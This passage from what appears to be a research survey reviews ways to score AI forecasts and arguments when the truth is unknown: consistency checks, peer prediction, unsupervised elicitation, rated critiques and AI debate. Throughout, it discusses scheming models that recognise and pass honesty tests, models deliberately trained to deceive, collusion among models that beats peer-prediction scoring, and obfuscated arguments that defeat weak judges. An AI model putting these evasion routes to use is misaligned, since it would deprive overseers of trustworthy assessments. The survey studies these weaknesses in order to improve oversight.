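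Failure on seed questions is more informative than success. If a researcher's 90% ranges miss most of next month's test results, there is little reason to trust their 2% estimate of the risk from next year's system. Success shows only that they know how uncertain to be about behaviour that researchers can measure. A red team can set a slightly harder test by training some models to conceal an objective and asking the panel how many will get past an audit. But those models conceal objectives only as well as the red team could teach them to, and the system the panel ultimately has to assess may be better at concealment than anyone on the red team.

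## Consistency and peer prediction: scoring answers when the truth is unknown

Seed questions test experts on something other than the question that matters. An organiser can also score answers to that question without knowing the truth, by checking whether a respondent's answers contradict each other or by measuring how well those answers predict other respondents' answers.

### A contradiction that costs money

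Let A be "the next model will fail an honesty audit" and B be "the developer will release it anyway". "A and B" can't happen unless A does, so nobody should think it more likely than A. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 30% and "A and B" 40%, and is willing to bet at those odds. A trader pays the forecaster $0.30 for a contract that pays $1 if A happens, and sells the forecaster a contract that pays $1 if both happen for $0.40.

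| What happens | Trader receives | Trader pays out | Profit, including the initial $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| A without B | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| Not A | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

The forecaster loses at least $0.10 whatever happens. This shows, without waiting for the audit, that at least one of the two probabilities is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. A forecaster whose probabilities are consistent can't lose money this way, but all of those probabilities may still be badly wrong.

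### Consistency tests for language models

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 contradicted itself on simple forecasting questions, such as whether an event would happen and whether it would not. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this work to ten kinds of check. They measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee in a simulated market. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit is

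−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give 0.01, which they count as a failure. Probabilities of 89% and 1% are also ten points away from 100%, but they give about 0.06, because errors near 0 or 1 are more costly. This suits safety assessments, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal.

OpenAI's o1-mini, then a strong reasoning model, failed the opposites check on 58% of questions from forecasting websites. It failed on 56% when the second question was only a paraphrase of the first. More consistent models also tended to forecast better. The correlation between the overall measure of contradiction and the Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. Part of this correlation arises because more capable models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.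 The comparison also included few models.

Some checks were much more informative than others. The best check required the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of "A and B". Its correlations with the Brier score were 0.92 and 0.71, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for the opposites check. One reason may be that the opposites check is easy to pass without knowing anything. A model that answers 50% to every question passes it, but fails the better check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

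ACCoRD applies the idea to conceptual questions, whose correct answers will never be known. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the index's three benchmarks. ACCoRD has 18 types of constraint, all on either probabilities or preference orderings. For example, "A and B" can't be more probable than A. One instance of a model gives the probability of A and another gives the probability of "A and B", so neither can adjust its answer to fit the other's. For preferences, it would be a contradiction to prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints, which an automated checker then reviewed. The researchers checked and approved 567 of these themselves, and only those count towards the index.

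Cooper and colleagues argue that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, people can't by default trust its reasoning on that set. This seems right, provided the inconsistency exceeds the normal variation between repeated answers to the same question. They do not argue that consistency is a reason for trust. As of August, even the best models were far from perfectly consistent, so the test can still reveal flaws in every model that might help with a safety assessment.

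### The surprisingly popular answer

When people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most say yes. The capital is Harrisburg, so a majority vote gets this wrong. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help, because both sides are about equally confident. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) also asked people to predict how others would vote. People who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them. People who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they knew about Harrisburg and also knew why others would get it wrong. As a result, "no" got more votes than the group as a whole had predicted. Prelec and colleagues propose choosing the answer that gets more votes than predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

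"A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" uses a simplified model to show why votes and confidence are not enough to identify the correct answer. The model compares the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
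| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. Majority voting undervalues expensive artworks because voters all know that expensive art is rare and guess low, so the vote counts this shared knowledge once for each voter. When a work was worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high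 price from 50% to about 25%.

Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the evidence available to the group is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong. The rule can find knowledge that only a minority has, but someone in the group must have it.

### Paying people to be honest

Prelec had already used the same comparison in 2004 to reward honesty. His Bayesian truth serum pays each respondent for accurate predictions of the vote, plus

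log(actual share of the answer they gave / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. In the Philadelphia model, "no" earns 0.62 and "yes" earns −0.19. Prelec intended the serum for opinions and private behaviour, where nobody else can know the right answer. It works because a person's own opinion is some evidence about other people's. Someone who holds an unusual opinion has reason to think it is more common than most people predict, so they should expect to earn most by reporting it.

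Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, is a simpler payment rule. Suppose that half of all papers are sound, and that a reviewer gets a good impression of 80% of sound papers and 20% of flawed ones. If two reviewers read the same paper, one who has a good impression should think there is a 68% chance that the other does too (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The organiser uses each reviewer's report to forecast the other's, predicting "sound" with probability 68% after a report of "sound" and 32% after "flawed". The organiser then pays each reviewer 1 minus the Brier score of the forecast based on their report.

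| What the reviewer does | What the other reviewer does | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | Reports honestly | 0.78 |
| Reports the opposite of their impression | Reports honestly | 0.65 |
| Always reports "sound" | Always reports "sound" | 0.90 |

Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither reviewer can gain by lying while the other is honest. But the last row, where both reviewers approve everything without reading it, is also an equilibrium, and it pays them more than honest reviewing does. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers and the organiser agree on how one reviewer's impression relates to the other's, and that a reviewer can't sell a favourable report for more than they would lose in payment by lying.

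### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a later version of the rule that deals with lazy agreement. One model's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, the predictor, estimates how likely the target answer is with and without the source. The source earns

log P(target | source) − log P(target).

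If every model always gives the same answer and the predictor already accounts for this, the source's answer doesn't improve the prediction, so the score is zero. When all the models share prior beliefs about how answers are related, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium scores higher. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, if there are enough models and their beliefs are drawn independently from one population. Models trained on much the same text, whose errors are known to be correlated, may not satisfy the independence condition.

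In their main experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then tried to undo the damage. They had four copies of Llama answer questions, one of them told to deceive, and scored the answers with a predictor about a sixtieth of Llama's size. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers restored most of its lost accuracy. Training it on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge, about fifty times the predictor's size, worked less well.

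Weaker predictors often worked better. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong predictor can work out most answers alone, so the source makes little difference. A weak one relies on the source and does much worse when it is deceptive. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter predictor but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so a developer who chose the larger predictor would be rewarding mistakes. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the predictor using questions with known answers. The method therefore still needs some ground truth, and the chosen predictor must also work on questions whose answers are unknown.

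Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Conceptual alignment research is probably closer to the humanities. Collusion also remains unsolved. With four participants and one 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers mostly still scored higher, so collusion doesn't always succeed.

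### Labels that predict each other

Mutual predictability can also draw out what a single model already knows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a model a set of claims without labels and searched for the labels with the highest value of

α × (sum of log P(each label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the total improves. If "true" and "false" really do track the truth, a model that understands the subject can infer each label from the rest.

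The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake and repeated the experiments. They then trained models on the labels the search had found.

| Task | Accuracy with these labels | Accuracy with human or correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Telling truths from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
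| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Guessing an author's gender from a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People get only about 60% on the last task, so the method elicited an ability that the model could not have learned from human labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding, though another reward model did the grading.

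The search can only find concepts that are already salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the search did no better than chance. On the task of comparing replies, without the penalty for contradictions, it almost always gave every claim the same label, because identical labels are very easy to predict.

A more worrying failure is that the model may give some other concept more weight than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of related methods, including one that takes less compute than Wen and colleagues' method and produces labels about as accurate. In one test, the methods had to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. Every method except one kind of ensemble produced labels that matched the statements'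 political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident on questions of political values, which had no correct answer, as on mathematics.

Rare problems were also difficult. When 99% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, methods without labels had at most a 75% chance of ranking a harmless sequence above a malicious one, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that learned from labels on a much easier task reached 87% with the larger of two models. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly when they have no correct answers to check against.

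### A group that shares a false theory

Suppose a developer asks ten AI models whether a new system is safe to release. All ten have learned from the same papers to assume that a system is honest everywhere if it passes honesty tests. But the new system is scheming and recognises the tests.

The models' answers pass the consistency checks. Before the tests, each model gives a 10% chance that the system is scheming, a 5% chance that a scheming system would pass, and a 99% chance that an honest one would. After the system passes, they all report a 0.6% chance that it is scheming, as Bayes' rule requires. If a scheming system actually had a 95% chance of passing, the right answer would be 9.6%, but the checks would not detect the error because both sets of probabilities are consistent.

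The checks can still catch the theory if it conflicts with something else the models believe. If asked separately, the models might agree that capable systems recognise almost every test and that a schemer would behave well in any test it recognised. Together these imply that a schemer would very probably pass, which contradicts the 5%. Even without a contradiction, people can see from the answers that the conclusion depends on the 5%, and can then argue about that number. But somebody has to think to ask about test recognition, and the checks would find no contradiction if the theory had shaped the models' answers on every subject the questions cover.

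Peer prediction has a different weakness here. The ten models are honest, so it rewards them for reporting a false belief. Suppose one model notices the problem and says "unsafe", and the predictor expects any model to say "safe" with probability 90%, which rises to 93% given another "safe" and falls to 63% given an "unsafe". For each of the nine others, the dissenter scores log(0.63/0.90), or −0.36, while a model that agrees scores +0.03. Honest dissent would score better only if some of the others were likely to have noticed the problem too. The dissenter might do better by explaining why the others will be fooled, since that would help to predict their answers. Peer prediction is still useful for catching a model that says something it doesn't believe, or gives a vague answer to avoid being wrong, as long as most of the others are honest.

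The surprisingly popular rule does better with one dissenter. If the nine predict that 1% of answers will be "unsafe" and the dissenter correctly predicts 10%, the average prediction is 1.9%. The actual share is 10%, so the rule chooses "unsafe". It would also choose a lone dissenter's wrong answer if the others had underestimated how common that answer was. A surprisingly popular minority answer is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not to accept the answer. If all ten models follow the theory, there is no minority answer for the rule to choose.

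Mutual predictability would probably find the false theory as easily as a true one, because either would let a model infer each label from the rest. The result on common misconceptions is some evidence against this, since the search mostly chose the truth over popular falsehoods. But people have already corrected those falsehoods in writing, and the models had probably read the corrections. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that such methods have no independent source of truth. The methods work to the extent that what the model learned in pretraining is close to the truth. The paper compares the process to reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two agree. Philosophers still debate when different people would reach the same result this way, and models with the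 same training could agree without any of them being right.

### When the signal becomes the reward

If the majority answer is wrong, training on these signals can make it unanimous. The simplest example is to have a model answer a question many times and reward the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the model's initially most likely answer then approaches 100%, whether that answer is right or wrong.

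Suppose that on 70 of 100 questions a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer more often. This training raises its average accuracy from 51% to 70%, but lowers its accuracy on the 30 harder questions from 30% to zero. A simple majority vote would have scored 70% without any training, and the split votes would have shown which questions were doubtful. After training, the model gives the same answer every time, so there are no split votes to identify those questions.

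Real training is similar in some ways. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority is wrong on a sharply higher share of questions as difficulty rises, and that each round of training strengthens the wrong answer on those questions. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes training as a race between the leading answers, in which an early lead tends to become permanent. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites work in which such training helped at first and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its own votes. Newer methods are meant to intervene before a wrong majority takes over, but their reward still comes from the model's own answers.

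Researchers have not settled when this kind of training works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors across a batch of questions are related. If wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, they can largely cancel out, and the training may resemble training on correct answers. Errors from a shared false theory don't cancel, because they all push the model in the same direction.

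Training with peer prediction and mutual predictability has produced good results, including the repaired Llama model and the Claude assistant. In both cases, however, the researchers calculated the scores or labels before training on them, so the model had little opportunity to influence the signal. Neither experiment tested what happens when a group of models trains together for a long time on each other's answers. Those models could learn shared conventions that make their answers easier to predict, like the two reviewers who approve everything.

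A model trained for consistency can score well by giving vague answers. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, without training the model. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used to adjust them, but they did not reliably do better on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate. A developer could detect this form of Goodhart's law by training on some types of check and keeping others secret, since a model that has only learned to pass the first set should still fail the second. Paleka and colleagues also suggest having an adversary look for new questions on which the model will contradict itself, which would make easy solutions such as vagueness harder to learn. Neither precaution would expose a false theory that is consistent throughout, because it contains no contradictions.

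## Judging arguments instead of conclusions

A false theory can pass every consistency check and still rest on a bad argument. People can sometimes see that an argument is bad without knowing whether its conclusion is true. Philosophers often rely on this ability because they have few settled conclusions to check their arguments against.

### What opponents in philosophy agree on

Few of the great debates in philosophy have ended, but the two sides often agree on which arguments anyone defending a serious view has to answer, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments. Cooper and colleagues take this as evidence that, for conceptual questions in general, arguments are easier to evaluate than answers, particularly when an argument is presented with the claims and theories it responds to.

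Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Bob could object that our intuitions about moral dilemmas depend on more than consequences, or that the theory breaks down if the universe already contains infinite wellbeing. Both objections are sensible, but if Alice had already explained why she distrusts those intuitions, Bob would have to do more than repeat them, and if she had limited her claim to a finite world, the second objection would be almost irrelevant. Readers can agree on how strong each objection is and still disagree about utilitarianism.

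The thesis is useful only if evaluating arguments helps people reach better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues support this premise by observing that people usually consider arguments when they want to answer a philosophical question. That shows that people rely on arguments, but not that doing so improves their conclusions. The available arguments may be a biased sample, since a field in which nearly everyone holds one view will have produced more arguments for it. Someone who has rated twenty arguments correctly also still has to combine them into a conclusion.

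### Rating a critique

To test models on this kind of judgement, Cooper and colleagues collected short texts that each defend a position, and critiques of each text. The version they described in September 2025 has 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Human experts rated every critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

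| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique asserts is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
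| Overall | Its quality, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength estimates how much of the position a critique refutes. For example, suppose a position has two independent reasons for its conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being right, and either would be enough. The conclusion then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting one reason would lower this to 50%, a third less, so a critique of that reason has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the chance that the reason is right, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6, which matches the fall from 75% to 62.5%. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers reject this", has a strength of zero.

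One position concerns the is/ought gap, the widely held view that nobody can derive a claim about what people ought to do from purely factual premises. It offers this as a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and even someone who thinks nobody ought to do anything can accept that she believes it. Another critique is about the second premise. The argument works only if this premise implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do, which is itself a moral claim. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. They could rate it without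 deciding whether anyone will ever derive an "ought" from an "is".

Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the failed critique 0.9, which was one of its largest errors on the dataset. It correctly identified the premise as describing a belief, but still classified it as one that "smuggles in" a moral claim.

### How far the raters agreed

Four experts rated the same 52 critiques separately, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. On a combined measure of all the scales, their first ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from that average by 0.17. The average includes each expert's own ratings, which makes the experts' differences from it slightly smaller.

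Raters who disagreed about one critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This is the most direct support for the thesis, but it is only one example. A firmer test would have the same people rate both arguments and conclusions, to see which they agree on more.

Three large disagreements remained after discussion. One was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free because only interference by others can do that. According to the critique, it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Overall ratings of this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling each rater found the comparison. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that such intuitions are closely related to people's views on the conclusion, so in these cases judging the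 argument isn't much easier than judging the answer. More often, though, raters disagreed because they had read an ambiguous text differently, which supports the idea that context helps.

The raters were a few like-minded colleagues. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the five other raters contributed 512 ratings between them. Cooper and colleagues released a larger version in August 2026, with 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments. A model that does well on this dataset therefore largely agrees with one careful philosopher, including on anything she has got wrong. Adding raters who disagree with her about AI risk would be valuable, because the index built on these ratings is meant for judging work on AI risk.

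### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The August version supplies 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which the same group at Redwood Research built with Anthropic. The consistency benchmark ACCoRD supplies 20%, and DTBench supplies the other 20%. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about situations in which one agent's decision is evidence of what similar agents, such as its copies, will do. Guessing would get 40% of these right, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Another 130 questions cover a model's own attitudes to such decisions, but they have no objectively correct answers and don't count towards the index.

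Epoch AI explains that a model's score on the rated arguments is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Because human ratings are noisy, even ideal judgement would score only about 85. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

As of 10 August, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. The best scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would approach the ceiling on the rated arguments in about a year. Developers have released stronger models since August, so the record is probably higher now.

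The overall figure slightly overstates how well models judge arguments, because the decision theory questions have become easy for them. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of those questions right, or about 97 on a scale where guessing scores zero. If Opus 5 did equally well on them, it must have averaged about 68 on the other two benchmarks, where the ceiling is about 89.

The cause of the improvement is unclear. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues found that letting a model reason at length before rating a critique made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. They suspected that models had learned to reason at length mainly on mathematics and code, and that this skill did not carry over to philosophy. But scores kept rising while developers trained models heavily on mathematics and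 code, so either some of the skill does carry over or developers improved the models' ratings in other ways.

Researchers also disagree about whether to speed up progress in AI conceptual reasoning. Cooper argues that AI safety needs conceptual reasoning because there is no obvious reference class for systems more capable than any human. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) replies that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of why they don't scheme. On this view, better reasoning would make models dangerous before they had contributed much to safety. Supporters of speeding it up accept that it could also accelerate scheming, but expect it to help safety more.

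The decision theory benchmark partly supports williawa's argument, because it tests reasoning about what one's copies will do, and copies of a model would need this skill to cooperate secretly without communicating. But models can already do this almost perfectly, at least in multiple-choice questions. If the weakness is disappearing anyway, relying on it for safety would help only for a short time. The question is then how much useful research models could do in that time without better conceptual reasoning.

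Developers could also train on the ratings, but a model could then learn to recognise who wrote a critique and score well without understanding it. Most of the model-written critiques are weak, and nearly all the long ones that Cooper's team wrote are strong. The dataset is much safer for testing a model that hasn't trained on it, though the same problem could still occur.

### The Counterexample Game

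*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether language models could make philosophical progress by criticising each other's work. Philosophers often examine a concept by proposing a definition, looking for a counterexample and repairing the definition. The models did this repeatedly for 20 concepts, such as friend, game and lying. For example, the first definition of a game was an activity done for fun. A model gave the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player, who isn't having fun but is still playing a game. Everyone who rated this counterexample accepted it.

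Five experts (the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy) judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced in the early rounds. On average, the experts considered 32% of them valid, while Opus 4.5 itself accepted 60%. A typical expert rejected 53% of the counterexamples that the model accepted, but accepted only 10% of those that the model rejected. Opus 4.5 would therefore be quite useful for discarding bad counterexamples, but its approval is weak evidence that a counterexample is valid. If a developer used that approval as a reward, a typical expert would reject about half of the rewarded counterexamples.

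The model also sometimes appealed to authority. When it accepted a counterexample about children's make-believe, which four of the five experts rejected, it cited how developmental psychologists and game theorists use the word "game". By Cooper and colleagues' standards, this appeal adds nothing to the argument.

Longer games did not produce better definitions. In chains of 50 rounds, with models from three companies taking turns at random, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, stopped improving after about two rounds. The share of counterexamples that Opus 4.5 considered valid fell from 48% to 9%, and the true share was probably lower because its ratings were lenient. The models were instructed to produce a counterexample every round, so they kept repairing faults that weren't there, often by adding special cases. The decline in valid counterexamples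 would have been a sign of success if the models had stopped objecting instead. Showing them the full history of the chain didn't help.

Some of the models were weak even at the time of the study, and the longest chains used the weak ones. Opus 4.5 did better alone, with 36% of its counterexamples valid by its own judgement, compared with 21% in the mixed chains. The study had no human comparison, and philosophers might also do badly if they had to produce 50 counterexamples in a row.

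Pairs of experts gave the same verdict only 57% to 78% of the time, which is not much better than chance when most counterexamples are bad. Cooper and colleagues' raters agreed more closely, but they had a long rubric and hours of discussion. The kind of argument probably matters too. Whether a bread bowl is a sandwich depends mostly on intuition, as does the comparison about legs that continued to divide Cooper's raters. The error in the Aunt Dahlia critique, however, is a logical one that anybody can point to. So the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions seems fairly reliable for faults in reasoning, but much less so for appeals to intuition.

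### Debate before a weaker judge

AI debate applies the same thesis to questions that people can't answer themselves. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, a way for people to supervise AI work they couldn't judge unaided. Developers would train the debaters to win, so debate produces truthful answers only if honesty is the winning strategy. Proponents hope it will be, because telling a convincing lie should be harder than refuting one.

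Suppose an answer depends on ten claims, each of those depends on ten more, and so on for five levels. The bottom level then has 100,000 claims, far too many to check. But if the answer is wrong, the opponent can point to a false claim at the first level, then to a false claim beneath it, until after five steps the judge has to check just one claim.

Irving and his co-authors gave this idea a mathematical form. A judge who can do only a limited amount of work can settle problems in the class NP, whose positive answers have short proofs, by reading a single argument. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class. PSPACE includes the problem of working out who can force a win in various board games, even when listing every line of play would take impossibly long. In an early demonstration, a simple program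 had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

Unlike perfect debaters, real debaters can't find every false step in an argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the resulting problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the argument fails. If the judge asks about any particular step, the honest debater has to answer that it is probably correct. The judge can't reject every long argument that survives such questioning, because some true conclusions also need long arguments.

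Cooper and colleagues think this problem is at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere, and they rate clarity partly for this reason. Rating clarity should catch an argument whose meaning is hard to pin down, but it helps less with an argument in which all 100 steps are clear and one is subtly false.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a solution. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator could give each step a 99% chance of being true. A prover that doesn't know which step is false can't reliably win by challenging one of these numbers, so it no longer benefits from hiding a flaw from everyone,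 including itself.

Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent. One important assumption is stability, which roughly means that a true conclusion must have some argument that doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37% if the steps are independent. The conclusion would need a stable argument, and nobody knows whether every important truth about AI safety has one.

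### Experiments with debate

Debate experiments on questions with known answers also test whether judging arguments leads to better conclusions. Early results were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people short arguments for opposing answers to reading-comprehension questions, but this did not make them more accurate. Later studies with longer or more skilful debates had better results. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate stories that the judges had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and let them support their claims with verified quotations from the story. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

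Training debaters to win could teach them tricks that fool the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested whether this happens in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They compared debate with consultancy, in which a lone consultant defends an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. In both, the judge sees the question but not the text it is about. Judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win, but not when consultants were trained to persuade. A trick is less likely to win a debate when an opponent can expose it. The result is encouraging because in most other examples of optimisation pressure in alignment research, training made a signal less trustworthy.

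In all of these experiments, however, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. A quotation from it is strong evidence, and a false claim about it is easy to expose. No such text exists for the question of whether a future system will scheme. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges the same information as the debaters but used judges weaker than the debaters, debate sometimes did worse than letting the judge answer alone.

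### Resolving a disagreement jointly

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with an alternative they call disagreement resolution. They asked pairs of models difficult multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 on which exactly one model was right. In debate, each model defended its original answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models shared the goal of finding the truth. Each turn, they looked for the crux of their disagreement, and each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model read the transcript and gave the final answer.

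| Help for the judge | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Judges who saw a debate did much better than judges with no help, but apparently only because they were given two good candidate answers. One of the two models was always right, so a judge who chose between their answers by tossing a coin would have scored 50%. Two separate explanations helped slightly more than a debate. This is evidence against the premise that hearing arguments leads to better conclusions, at least when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. The judges in the main experiment, GPT-4o mini and a small version of Gemma, are now very old, and a stronger judge in a further test did better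 with debate than with disagreement resolution.

Disagreement resolution got the best average, but it leaves the judge with almost nothing to do. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607. Almost all of the protocol's errors were therefore cases in which two models confidently agreed on the wrong answer, with no objection to alert the judge as there would be in a debate. Jiang and colleagues call these cases agreement traps and warn that they could lead people to rely too much on the models.

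Jiang and colleagues also suggest that better-calibrated models are more likely to agree on the truth. In their data, the models' stated confidence had low errors when the models chose the right answer and high errors when they chose the wrong one. But the models could state only low, medium or high confidence, which the researchers counted as 25%, 50% and 75%. A model that always claimed high confidence would have an average squared error of 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The models' actual errors were 0.07 to 0.14 when right and 0.41 to 0.55 when wrong. They seem to have been confident most of the time whether they were right or not, so their confidence would give a judge little warning of a wrong answer.

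In an adversarial collaboration, human opponents who find the crux of their dispute can agree on an experiment to test it. Disagreement resolution is similar, but these models could only discuss the crux until one gave way. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth, and accept that a dishonest model would undermine either protocol. They also didn't train any models on the outcome, so the study doesn't show what would happen if developers rewarded agreement. Joint resolution seems useful in overseeing alignment research as a way to narrow a dispute before a human judge sees it, provided the judge also sees the original answers and which model changed its answer.

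### Putting the answers back together

Even if debate settled every small claim correctly, someone would still have to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues raise this objection to using debate for an overall safety assessment, because the smaller answers are uncertain and their errors are correlated.

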